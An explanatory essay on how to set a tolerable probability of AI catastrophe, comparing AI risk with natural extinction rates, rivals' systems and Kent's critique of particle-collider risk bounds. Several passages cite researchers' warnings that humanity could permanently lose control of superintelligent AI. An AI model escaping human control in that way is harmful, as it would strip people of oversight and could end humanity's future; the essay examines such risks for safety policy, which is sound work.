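# Setting a tolerable probability of AI catastrophe by comparison with background and counterfactual risk

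## What a tolerable probability of catastrophe is and what it can be compared with

A tolerable probability of catastrophe is the highest chance of disaster that a society, or someone acting for it, will accept from an activity. Safety regulators have worked with such numbers for decades. American aviation guidance sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. With advanced AI, where the feared harm is the end of humanity and there is no record of past accidents to count, people disagree about both the number and how to set it. A popular approach is to require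 that AI be no more dangerous than some other risk that people already live with or would face anyway.

The need for a number is especially clear in guaranteed-safe AI, an approach proposed in 2024 by David Dalrymple and co-authors including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. It has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. The safety specification states, also mathematically, which of those effects are allowed. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. For a system that runs an electricity grid, the world model would describe how switching decisions change the load on each line, the specification would rule out cutting power to a hospital, and the verifier would have to prove that the system's decisions never cause such a cut.

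"Never" is rarely available. Storms, equipment faults and human behaviour enter the world model as chances, so the most that a proof can deliver is a bound on a probability:

P(harm within T years) ≤ ε

Somebody has to decide what counts as harm, how long T is and how large ε (epsilon) may be. The verifier only checks whether the inequality holds for a given ε, so a proof for ε = 0.01 is as valid as one for ε = 0.00000001.

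The bound also depends on the world model being right. Suppose there is a probability δ that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The chance of harm is at most ε if the model is right, but could be as high as 1 if it is wrong, because the proof then gives no assurance. The overall risk is therefore at most ε + δ, and keeping this bound below a tiny threshold requires δ to be tiny too. With ε at one in 100 million and δ at one in 1,000, the bound on overall risk is about one in 1,000.

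Estimating a risk and setting a limit on it are separate tasks, though public debate often confuses them. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent system. Tegmark's own estimate of the danger from a highly advanced system is 90 percent. A company that calculated this probability would still have to decide, or have somebody else decide, what level is too high.

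### What counts as the catastrophe

For the gravest AI risks, the harm in the inequality is an existential catastrophe, which is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future potential. Extinction is one kind, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why the two are not the same. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so what matters is premature extinction. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* also need not be a disaster if humans have evolved into a successor species whose members live equally good lives. Greaves therefore refines the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", but this still leaves out some comparable losses. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave survivors at subsistence level, with advanced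 civilisation never re-emerging, or a totalitarian regime might use new technology to control the whole world permanently. Nobody need go extinct early in either case, yet the loss could be on a similar scale. Greaves therefore counts any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, as an existential catastrophe.

The choice of ε, the tolerable probability of catastrophe, depends partly on a moral assumption. On a totalist view, which ranks outcomes by the summed welfare of everyone who ever lives, extinction is enormously bad because it rules out so many future lives. On person-affecting views, which judge an outcome by its effects on particular people, it is much less clear how bad it is that those future people would never exist. Two regulators who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about how low ε should be.

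Greaves allows that AI could replace humans without an existential catastrophe from the impartial point of view, provided that the successors shared the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. A system that killed every human and left flourishing machines behind could therefore meet a safety specification that copied the narrow definition word for word. A specification meant to forbid that outcome has to mention humanity explicitly.

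Mass death is also distinct from existential catastrophe. A plague that killed half the world's people would be the worst event in recorded history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if alignment methods are no sturdier by the time someone builds it. Christiano added, "If that happens then most people could die." The two statements describe different events with separate probabilities. Permanent loss of control could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died of it, and a limit on expected deaths would not cover that case.

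Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten extinction, or a collapse on the way to it, but they do not lead to permanent dictatorships. People who compare a natural extinction rate with the total existential risk from AI are therefore comparing the risk of one kind of existential catastrophe with the risk of all kinds.

### From a yearly rate to a cumulative probability

A probability of catastrophe means little without a time period. AI researchers often quote a "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI ends in disaster, without specifying one, while safety regulators mostly quote rates per hour or per year. The hazard rate connects the two. It is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

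Take a constant hazard rate of h per year and cut a period of T years into n short slices. The chance of getting through one slice is about 1 − hT/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − hT/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter this product approaches exp(−hT). The probability that the catastrophe has happened by the end of the period is whatever is left:

P(catastrophe within T years) = 1 − exp(−hT)

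If h is 0.001 per year and T is 100 years, hT is 0.1 and the cumulative probability is 9.5 percent. This is slightly less than 10 percent because once a catastrophe has happened, a first catastrophe can't happen in any later year. When hT is very small, the probability is almost exactly hT. If the rate changes over time, the same formula works with the sum of the yearly rates in place of hT.

The period matters when comparing probabilities, as Russell's proposal shows. In testimony of December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, Russell put the extinction risk that people would find acceptable at "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. Commentators often compare this with the one in ten that some AI executives acknowledge, as Koch does in *The men who made AI think it might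 kill us all*. But Russell's figure is an annual rate, while the executives' figure is usually quoted without a period. Over a century, one in 100 million per year adds up to one in a million. If the executives mean one in ten over the same century, their risk is 100,000 times larger. If they mean one in ten within a single year, it is ten million times larger. Both gaps are enormous, but the hundredfold difference between them comes entirely from the period.

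The unit of activity matters in the same way as the unit of time. If each system is allowed a risk of one in 100 million per year, a thousand independent systems at that limit have a combined risk of about one in 100,000 per year. Anyone who quotes a threshold should therefore say whether it covers one training run, one company or the whole industry.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed number that does not depend on other risks. The aviation limit is absolute because it does not loosen in a year when the roads are more dangerous. A relative threshold is set by reference to another risk. Koessler and colleagues note that when American nuclear regulators set safety goals in the 1980s, they considered the risk from coal, the competing source of electricity.

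Russell's proposal sets an absolute threshold but justifies it by comparison with the danger from asteroids. Because that danger barely changes from one century to the next, it makes little practical difference whether a regulator writes "one in 100 million" or "no worse than asteroids". The choice matters much more when the comparison risk changes faster. A threshold tied to the risk from other companies' AI systems, for example, would loosen whenever those systems became more dangerous.

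Advocates of relative thresholds for AI have used three main comparators. A hypothetical system with a 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe in its first year of use shows how much they differ.

**Natural extinction risk.** Humanity has always lived with some chance that an asteroid or a supervolcano would end it, and people do not organise their lives around that chance. The argument is that an AI system that added no more risk than this would leave humanity's prospects about the same. In his testimony, Russell asked for assurance that AI is no more dangerous than the "background risk that we face from asteroids". The imagined system is a million times too dangerous if the limit is one in 100 million per year.

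**Harms that AI could prevent.** A capable system might also make other catastrophes less likely, for example by speeding up the design of vaccines against an engineered pandemic. Let b be the probability of catastrophe from all other causes without the system, and b′ the lower probability with it. If these probabilities are small enough to roughly add, the system reduces the total risk whenever its own risk, ε, plus b′ is less than b. For example, if other causes carried a 3 percent risk this year, and a system with a 1 percent risk of its own cut that to 1 percent, the total would fall from 3 percent to 2 percent. A broader version also counts the deaths from disease and ageing that AI might avert. Those are not existential catastrophes, so this version also requires weighing lives saved now against the loss of humanity's whole future.

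**Rivals' systems.** One argument is that the technology will arrive anyway, so a careful developer should build it before a careless one does. If a rival would otherwise release a system with a 5 percent risk, and the imagined system would keep it off the market, then accepting a 1 percent risk lowers the total by four percentage points. The competitive pressure behind this argument is real. Russell testified that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had voiced concern about being in a race that the companies "couldn't pull out of". Koessler and colleagues worry that, under this reasoning, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

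A single system with an agreed risk estimate therefore fails the first comparison by a factor of a million and passes the other two. This disagreement comes from the choice of comparator, so better risk estimates would not remove it.

### What a comparison is supposed to settle

People use comparisons to argue about whether a risk deserves attention, whether it is negligible, and whether anyone may impose it on others. A comparison can be good evidence on one of these questions and useless on another.

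Comparing AI risk with other risks is easiest to justify when the aim is to decide whether AI deserves attention. Axios observed that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, though inside an AI laboratory that figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. This is a fair reason to look hard at AI, and it needs no exact threshold. It is less safe to infer that a smaller risk deserves less attention, because it can still deserve more effort if people can do something about it. The size of the possible loss also matters. Greaves points out that when the loss is this large, even a tiny cut in its probability could plausibly have very high expected value.

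Whether a risk is negligible depends on how one measures it. A yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million gives each person a one in 100 million chance of dying from it that year, which is a hundred times below the level that British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable. Across eight billion people, the same risk amounts to 80 expected deaths a year, not counting future generations. Some regulators are stricter still about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues describe caps the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people at 0.00001 divided by N squared. For eight billion deaths, the formula gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year, which is hundreds of trillions of times stricter than Russell's figure. The Dutch authorities wrote the rule for reactor accidents, and it may well be absurd at this scale. Still, people disagree on moral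 grounds about whether a single vast disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread out over time, and the frequency of asteroid impacts is irrelevant to that question.

A risk is not acceptable just because it is smaller than another risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson called this mistake the sheer size fallacy, one of ten he described in *Fallacies of Risk*. Curry (2013), in a blog post also titled *Fallacies of risk*, reproduced its form: X is accepted, Y is a smaller risk than X, so Y should be accepted. The conclusion does not follow, because people may accept X for reasons that do not apply to Y, such as benefiting from X or being unable to stop it.

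Imposing a risk on other people raises issues that the size of the risk cannot settle. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson gives the example of someone who takes a risk to earn a fortune. It matters whether that person or someone else is in danger, even when the expected harm is the same. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell has accused the big technology companies of playing "Russian roulette". If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because someone playing Russian roulette ordinarily risks only their own life.

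Moral philosophers have found it hard to say when imposing a risk is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that if everyone had a strict right not to bear any extra risk from others, nobody could drive a car through a town where other people live. Requiring each person's actual consent fails for the same reason, because every resident could veto every driver. Robert Nozick pointed out that allowing risks below a cut-off probability fits poorly with the idea of rights, since stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. Hansson's suggestion, which the encyclopedia also describes, is that each person has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that others may override it when the risk is part of a fair exchange. For example, you and I put each other at some risk by driving, and we are both better off with roads.

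Advanced AI fits this pattern badly. A few companies create the risk and everyone alive bears it, including people who own no shares in those companies and may never use their products. The benefits may spread widely enough to make the exchange fair, but someone has to show that, and a comparison with the asteroid rate doesn't help because no one imposes the asteroid risk. A rival's willingness to impose a larger risk also doesn't mean that the people who would bear the smaller one have consented to it.

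Someone also has to choose ε. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, separates the ethical question of who should evaluate a risk, and by which rules, from that of when anyone may impose it. Koessler and colleagues favour regulators over companies, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives when the harm would fall on outsiders. Russell has likewise asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*. A national government is a better judge than a company with a product to sell, but it answers only to its own citizens, and an existential catastrophe would also affect people in other countries.

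## How likely nature alone is to end humanity

Comparing AI risk with natural extinction risk requires an estimate of the natural risk, but we cannot get one by counting past cases because humans have never gone extinct. Adding up the estimated extinction risk from each known natural hazard would leave out undiscovered ones. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids this problem by starting from how long humanity has lasted. Long survival is evidence against a high extinction rate, whatever the hazards were.

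### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

Let m be the natural extinction rate, the yearly probability of human extinction from causes not made by humans. If m is constant, then by the hazard-rate formula

P(survival for T years) = exp(−mT)

Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so T is roughly 200,000 years. If m were one in 10,000, mT would be 20 and the chance of lasting this long would be about one in 500 million. If m were one in 100 million, the chance would be 99.8 percent. Humanity did last this long, so the evidence favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 500 million. Statisticians call exp(−mT) the likelihood of m when they hold T fixed and compare different values of m.

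Turning likelihoods into a bound means choosing a cut-off, c, below which a rate fits the record too badly to take seriously. Setting exp(−mT) equal to c gives

m = ln(1/c) / T

With a cut-off of one in a million, ln(1/c) is 13.8 and m is 0.000069, or about one in 14,000 per year. With a cut-off of one in ten, ln(1/c) is 2.3 and m is 0.0000115, or about one in 87,000 per year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe the true rate as "almost guaranteed" to be below one in 14,000 and "likely" to be below one in 87,000. Over a century, these rates add up to 0.69 percent (one in 145) and 0.115 percent (one in 870).

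The probability that the bound is wrong depends on prior beliefs as well as the survival record, so it is not the same as the cut-off. Suppose somebody initially gives even chances to m being one in 87,000 or one in 100 million. The survival record should reduce their probability for the higher rate to about 9 percent. Somebody who initially thought the higher rate ten times as probable as the lower would end up thinking the two about equally likely.

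Older starting points for "humanity" make the bounds tighter. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried three besides the Ethiopian fossils:

| Record starts with | Length (years) | Bound with cut-off of 1 in 10 | Same, per century | Bound with cut-off of 1 in a million | Same, per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 per year | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,000 per year | 1 in 145 |
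| Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 per year | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 23,000 per year | 1 in 230 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 per year | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 43,000 per year | 1 in 430 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 per year | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 140,000 per year | 1 in 1,400 |

The last row is the most impressive but the hardest to interpret. Several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, but the genus survived because others remained. Only *Homo sapiens* is left now, so the bound of one in 870,000 applies to it only if its present risk is no higher than the risk its whole ancestral line faced.

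The rate also need not have been constant. If it varied, the same calculation bounds its average over the whole period, so some millennia could have been more dangerous than most.

### Checks against other species and known hazards

Extinction rates in other animals are a partial check on these bounds, since similar processes probably drove their extinctions. The highest mammal rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite from the fossil record is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about one in 560,000 per species per year. Another fossil study gives 0.4 per million. Estimates from DNA-based family trees are 0.2 to 0.4 per million for primates and 0.023 for mammals generally, though critics dispute that method. All of these rates are well below the bounds from the 200,000-year record. The highest is above the one-in-870,000 bound, so the mammal data support the cautious bounds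 better than the tightest one.

Human relatives seem to have gone extinct somewhat faster than typical mammals. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record, which corresponds to an extinction rate of roughly one in a million per year. That rate may not be wholly natural, because *Homo sapiens* probably drove some of those species extinct. Humans today also have advantages that most mammals lack, including a worldwide range, a huge population and a varied diet.

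Scientists have estimated how often some individual hazards occur. The intervals below are the ones that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected, converted into a chance per century:

| Event | Average interval (years) | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million | 1 in 60,000 |
| Eruption of over 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 to 1.1 million | 1 in 170 to 1 in 11,000 |
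| Flood basalt (vast, long-lasting lava flows) | 32 million | 1 in 320,000 |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Vacuum decay (a hypothetical collapse of space itself) | over 1 billion | under 1 in 10 million |

These are frequencies of events, and most of the more common events would leave survivors. If supervolcanoes erupt once every 17,000 years, their rate exceeds every bound in the first table except the loosest. (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that it exceeds even that bound, but one in 17,000 is lower than one in 14,000.) If every such eruption killed everyone, humanity's long survival would be very surprising.

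Evidence from Toba, a supervolcano in Indonesia that erupted about 74,000 years ago, suggests that humans can survive such eruptions. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, which some researchers once thought had nearly wiped humans out. Most great apes also show no genetic sign of a population crash at that time. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that volcanologists doubt any single eruption could cause human extinction.

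Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids more accurately than a long-run average would allow because they can look for the asteroids themselves. They have found more than 96 percent of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre across, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* (2025). ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that takes these surveys into account and puts the chance of an impact of this size in the coming century at one in 120,000, against one in 5,000 from the long-run frequency. This 24-fold reduction comes entirely from better information. It should therefore be clear whether "the risk from asteroids" means the long-run average or the risk in this particular century. Most impacts of this size would also fall well short of causing extinction. Some scholars think that a few human populations would survive even an asteroid ten kilometres across,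 like the one that probably killed off the dinosaurs.

If every event in the table except the one-kilometre impacts and the supervolcanoes ended humanity, the yearly risk of extinction from these events would be about one in five million. This total is still a fifth of the tightest survival bound, though it omits unknown hazards.

Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, reached a lower figure in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. The online *Summary of The Precipice* explains that humans live in so many environments that probably only a mass extinction could wipe them out, and that there have been five in 540 million years. That is about one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century, the same as Russell's figure. This assumes that every mass extinction would kill all humans and that nothing smaller would. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that the fossil record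 also contains 13 lesser mass extinctions, and including them roughly triples the rate.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

The evidence from humanity's survival so far may be biased, because only survivors can observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that even if some cosmic disaster sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves on a planet that had escaped, and might wrongly conclude that such disasters were rare.

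Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave this idea its name and a simple model. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period and Q the chance that humans survive it. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that people alive afterwards have such a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe has a one in two chance of striking a planet (P = 0.5), and people have a one in ten chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1). Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 are spared and 500 are struck, and people survive on 50 of those struck. Observers therefore exist on 550 planets, and only 50 of those, or one in 11, have a catastrophe in their history. The true chance, one in two, is 5.5 times higher. The gap grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. For one that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should place no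 confidence in estimates based on the historical record.

They expect the bias to matter most for hazards whose frequency people infer mainly from traces on Earth, such as old craters and volcanic deposits. No human could find the crater of a recent impact big enough to have prevented human evolution. Evidence from beyond Earth is less vulnerable to this bias. For example, astronomers can estimate how often stars explode by watching other galaxies, where an explosion doesn't affect whether anyone on Earth is alive to see it.

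Tegmark and Bostrom had already looked for evidence that the bias would not affect. If sterilising disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to reach them. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They combined this date with a model of how often habitable planets form, and calculated that such disasters strike a given planet at most about once in a billion years. The result covers only events that permanently sterilise a planet, so it excludes an eruption that killed every human but left other species alive.

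In their 2019 paper, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test whether the bias could undermine their bounds on the human extinction rate. They assume that humans had to reach "observerhood", the ability to study their own past, some time after *Homo sapiens* first appeared. They then recalculate the likelihood of each extinction rate, counting only histories in which humans reached observerhood. They do this for four models of when observerhood arrives: by chance at a constant rate, by chance at a rising rate, through several chance steps in sequence, or after a fixed waiting time.

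In the constant-rate model, the bias is small. Even if observerhood would normally take billions of years to emerge, the one-in-87,000 bound loosens only to about one in 50,000, and the one-in-14,000 bound to about one in 12,000. This is because a high extinction rate leaves very little time for observers to emerge. Suppose extinction typically came within 1,000 years and observerhood normally took a million. The rare humans who became observers would typically have done so after about 1,000 years. They would still be very unlikely to find 200,000 years of history behind them, so a long record remains evidence of a low extinction rate.

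The fixed waiting time removes that protection. If observers cannot appear before τ years have passed, only the years after τ count as evidence, and the likelihood becomes exp(−m(T − τ)). With τ at 195,000 years, a 200,000-year record provides no more evidence than a 5,000-year one. The rising-rate and multi-step models have nearly the same effect when their parameters make early observers almost impossible.

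Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject such models as overconfident. If the extinction rate were one in 10,000 per year and observers took exactly 200,000 years to emerge, humanity's chance of surviving that long would have been exp(−20), or about one in 500 million. (They print one in 200 million.) They argue that anyone willing to believe in luck on that scale should also allow some chance that observers could emerge early. Some archaeological evidence supports this. Modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but traces of it in Africa go back 164,000 years. If some groups developed it over 100,000 years before others, a rigid timetable looks implausible.

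Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the record needs no correction. Suppose Jack studies past supervolcanic eruptions from Earth, and Jill studies the same eruptions from Mars. If an eruption had ended life on Earth, Jill could have discovered it, but Jack would not have existed to do so. Still, they have the same facts about what did happen. Jill can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, and Thomas sees no reason for Jack to conclude otherwise. Jack's evidence supports the same conclusion even though he could not easily have had different evidence.

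On this view, the factor of 5.5 is calculated correctly but applied to the wrong problem. It is a measure of how rarely survivors would see eruptions if the true chance were one in two, whereas Jack needs to infer the true chance from the eruptions he sees. In a simple example, a million violent planets have an eruption in half of all periods, and a million calm ones have an eruption in one period out of 11. On both kinds, life has a one-in-ten chance of surviving each eruption. After 11 periods, life remains on only about 1,400 of the violent planets. Their inhabitants have seen one eruption on average, so their planets look calm, an effect called the anthropic shadow. But life also remains on about 391,000 calm planets. Among the planets whose inhabitants have seen exactly one eruption in 11 periods, about 38,600 are calm and 540 are violent, so inhabitants who take that record at face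 value will be right about 72 times for every time they are wrong.

The general formula gives the same answer. If the chance of an eruption per period is p, the probability of seeing k eruptions in N periods and surviving all of them is

C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to place k eruptions among N periods. The deadliness of eruptions enters only through Qᵏ, which does not contain p. For any fixed Q above zero, the value of p that best fits the record is therefore k/N, the observed frequency. Ćirković and colleagues use the same expression when they extend their own model to a series of disasters. Their single-event calculation leaves out the fact that having survived so long is itself evidence of a low rate.

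Thomas makes a similar objection to the bias test in the 2019 paper. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take the arrival of human observers as given and ask what 200,000 years of survival adds, but the arrival of observers is also evidence that the extinction rate is low. When Thomas includes everything known, the likelihood becomes exp(−mT) multiplied by a number that does not depend on m, where m is the extinction rate and T is how long humanity has survived. The original bounds therefore do not change, even if humans take a fixed 200,000 years to become observers.

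Thomas acknowledges that one step in this argument is open to dispute, namely matching one's confidence to known chances, as people normally do when they give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads. Some theories about how to reason from one's own existence imply that people should not do this when the outcome affects how many people will ever live, as a fatal eruption would. Thomas thinks that ordinary reasoning about chances should not have to wait for philosophers to settle that question. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, objects more broadly that the same problem arises for any filtered sample, and that established statistical methods deal with it without referring to observers.

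Thomas's argument seems stronger, at least for the simple models that both sides use. But the dispute matters little for the bounds on the natural extinction rate, because even the full correction weakens them by less than a factor of two under the constant-rate model. Someone would have reason to discard the bounds only if they rejected Thomas's argument and also thought that early observers were practically impossible.

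### Why a bound makes a generous allowance

The survival record can rule out a high natural extinction rate, but it can't show how low the rate is. Over 200,000 years, a rate of one in 100 million a year gives a 99.8 percent chance of survival, and a rate ten times higher gives 98 percent. No realistic improvement in fossil dating would make it possible to distinguish the two rates. Defending a figure as low as Russell's requires evidence about particular hazards or mass extinctions, and a judgement about which of them would kill everyone.

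The record also concerns only extinction. The blog post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that the argument applies less well to unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia, and says that Ord acknowledges this in *The Precipice*. Stone Age hunters did not depend on power grids or global food trade, so an eruption that they survived could still bring down an industrial civilisation. We cannot learn from fossils whether the survivors would ever rebuild.

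Modern technology has changed even natural risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the 2019 figure ignores how old threats interact with the fragilities of today's civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues themselves give two examples: air travel could spread a disease that would once have died out locally, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Their bounds still offer a rough check on claims about modern risk. For natural disease to carry a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of extinction now, modern conditions must have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the loosest bound allows, and at least 870 times as dangerous as the tightest allows. Technology can also reduce natural risk. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes,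 which suggests that people could deflect a dangerous asteroid if they found it early enough.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose their assumptions so that the true natural rate would almost certainly be lower than their bound. One in 14,000 per year is therefore a cautious number for a forecaster who wants to avoid understating natural risk, but a very permissive one for a regulator who wants to allow AI no more risk than nature already imposes. It would allow about 550,000 expected deaths a year among eight billion people, compared with 80 under Russell's limit. Even the tightest bound in the table, one in 870,000, is more than 100 times looser than Russell's figure.

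An allowance set in this way would also depend on how much people know about the past. Starting the record with the Moroccan fossils instead of the Ethiopian ones lowers the near-certain bound from one in 14,000 to one in 23,000. A forecaster can treat this as new information. But if the bound were the legal limit, the change would cut the risk that AI companies may impose by more than a third, even though the danger from asteroids and volcanoes had stayed the same.

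## Is an avoidable risk acceptable because it is smaller than natural risk?

Even an exact figure for the natural extinction rate would leave open whether anyone may add to it. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, took up that question after a dispute over whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Kent calls the case for allowing a small extra risk "the argument of dominant risk". Spelled out, it runs:

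1. Humanity already faces some risk of extinction.
2. A new activity would add a smaller risk.
3. A new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks that already exist.
4. So the new activity is acceptable.

Supporters of the argument disagree about which existing risks count. The broadest version includes all of them, even nuclear war and climate change. If nuclear war had a one-in-10,000 chance of ending humanity each year, a laboratory could run an experiment with a one-in-20,000 chance of doing the same. Even riskier experiments would become acceptable if governments handled their weapons more carelessly. A narrower version avoids this perverse result by including only natural risks that nobody can currently avoid. Both versions also have a stricter form, in which the new risk must be very small compared with the existing one.

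### The asteroid test

The asteroid test puts a number on the narrower version. Kent treats a large asteroid impact as the greatest natural extinction risk that anyone can estimate reasonably well. An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so the yearly chance is 10⁻⁸. Humanity might survive, and Kent allows for this with up to one further factor of ten:

yearly extinction risk = P(impact) × P(extinction if there is an impact) ≈ 10⁻⁸ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹

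An artificial risk passes the test if it is below about one in a billion per year or, in the stricter form, far below that. Kent reports that several people involved in policy at the Brookhaven and CERN physics laboratories discussed versions of the test as a possible justification for running their colliders.

The factor of ten is a guess. If a few human populations would almost certainly survive such an impact, as some scholars think, the limit should be even lower. But the test at least starts from a hazard that astronomers can measure, and it is about 70,000 times stricter than the one-in-14,000 bound from humanity's survival record. It allows eight expected deaths a year among eight billion people.

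### Killer strangelets and 120 expected deaths

The collider was Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The worry was that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, that would destroy the Earth. For that to happen, stable strange matter would have to exist, some of it would have to carry negative charge, and the collisions would have to produce it. The strangelet would then have to survive slowing down in ordinary matter and fuse with one nucleus after another until it had consumed the planet. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

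Two groups also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have been striking heavy nuclei in the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and the Moon is still there. Wit Busza and colleagues used its survival to bound the danger. Arnon Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of supernovae, since stars would also be vulnerable to strangelets. These are the bounds for RHIC's planned ten-year run, with the deaths that each would imply if the true risk were as high as the bound allows:

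| Evidence | Highest risk over ten years | Highest risk per year | Expected deaths over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 2 in a trillion | 0.12 |
| Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 2 in 10 million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 60,000 |
| Supernovae, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 2 in a billion | 120 |

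The last column is Kent's main contribution. A risk of two in 100 million sounds trivial, and Kent notes that an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack is about the same. But this risk applied to everyone at once:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 people = 120 deaths

Kent uses two assumptions from risk analysis to justify treating 120 expected deaths as seriously as 120 certain ones. The first is that a sensible community is risk averse, so it regards a gamble as no better than its average outcome. The second is that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. If both hold, a two-in-100-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people. Kent thinks the experiment would clearly never have won political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people, whatever its scientific benefits.

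Alvaro de Rujula, who led CERN's panel on the question, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. People disagree about how to compare one vast disaster with many small ones. But to arrive at a figure below 120 expected deaths on these assumptions, someone would have to take the strange view that killing six billion people together is less bad than killing them separately.

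The 120 deaths are an upper bound, and if accepted physics is right, the true risk is zero. Kent argues only that anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk were equal to it. The bounds also fail the asteroid test, which sets a limit of one in a billion per year. The main supernova bound is twice that limit, and the most cautious Moon bound is a thousand times higher than the limit.

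Some of the physicists misread their own numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that their bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. At their bound of two in 100 million per ten-year run, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in those 50 million runs would be 63 percent. Busza and colleagues first said that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such judgements after Kent criticised them, and also tightened their bounds tenfold. Kent believed that the American government had authorised the experiment partly because of the first version, and knew of no attempt to seek approval again. Kent proposes that experts with no stake in the experiment help agree on an acceptable risk well before anyone calculates the actual one.

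The bounds also depend on assumptions about how strangelets form and move. Kent observes in a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that in ordinary research scientists often dismiss a hypothesis with a 1 percent chance of being right. But when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is far from negligible.

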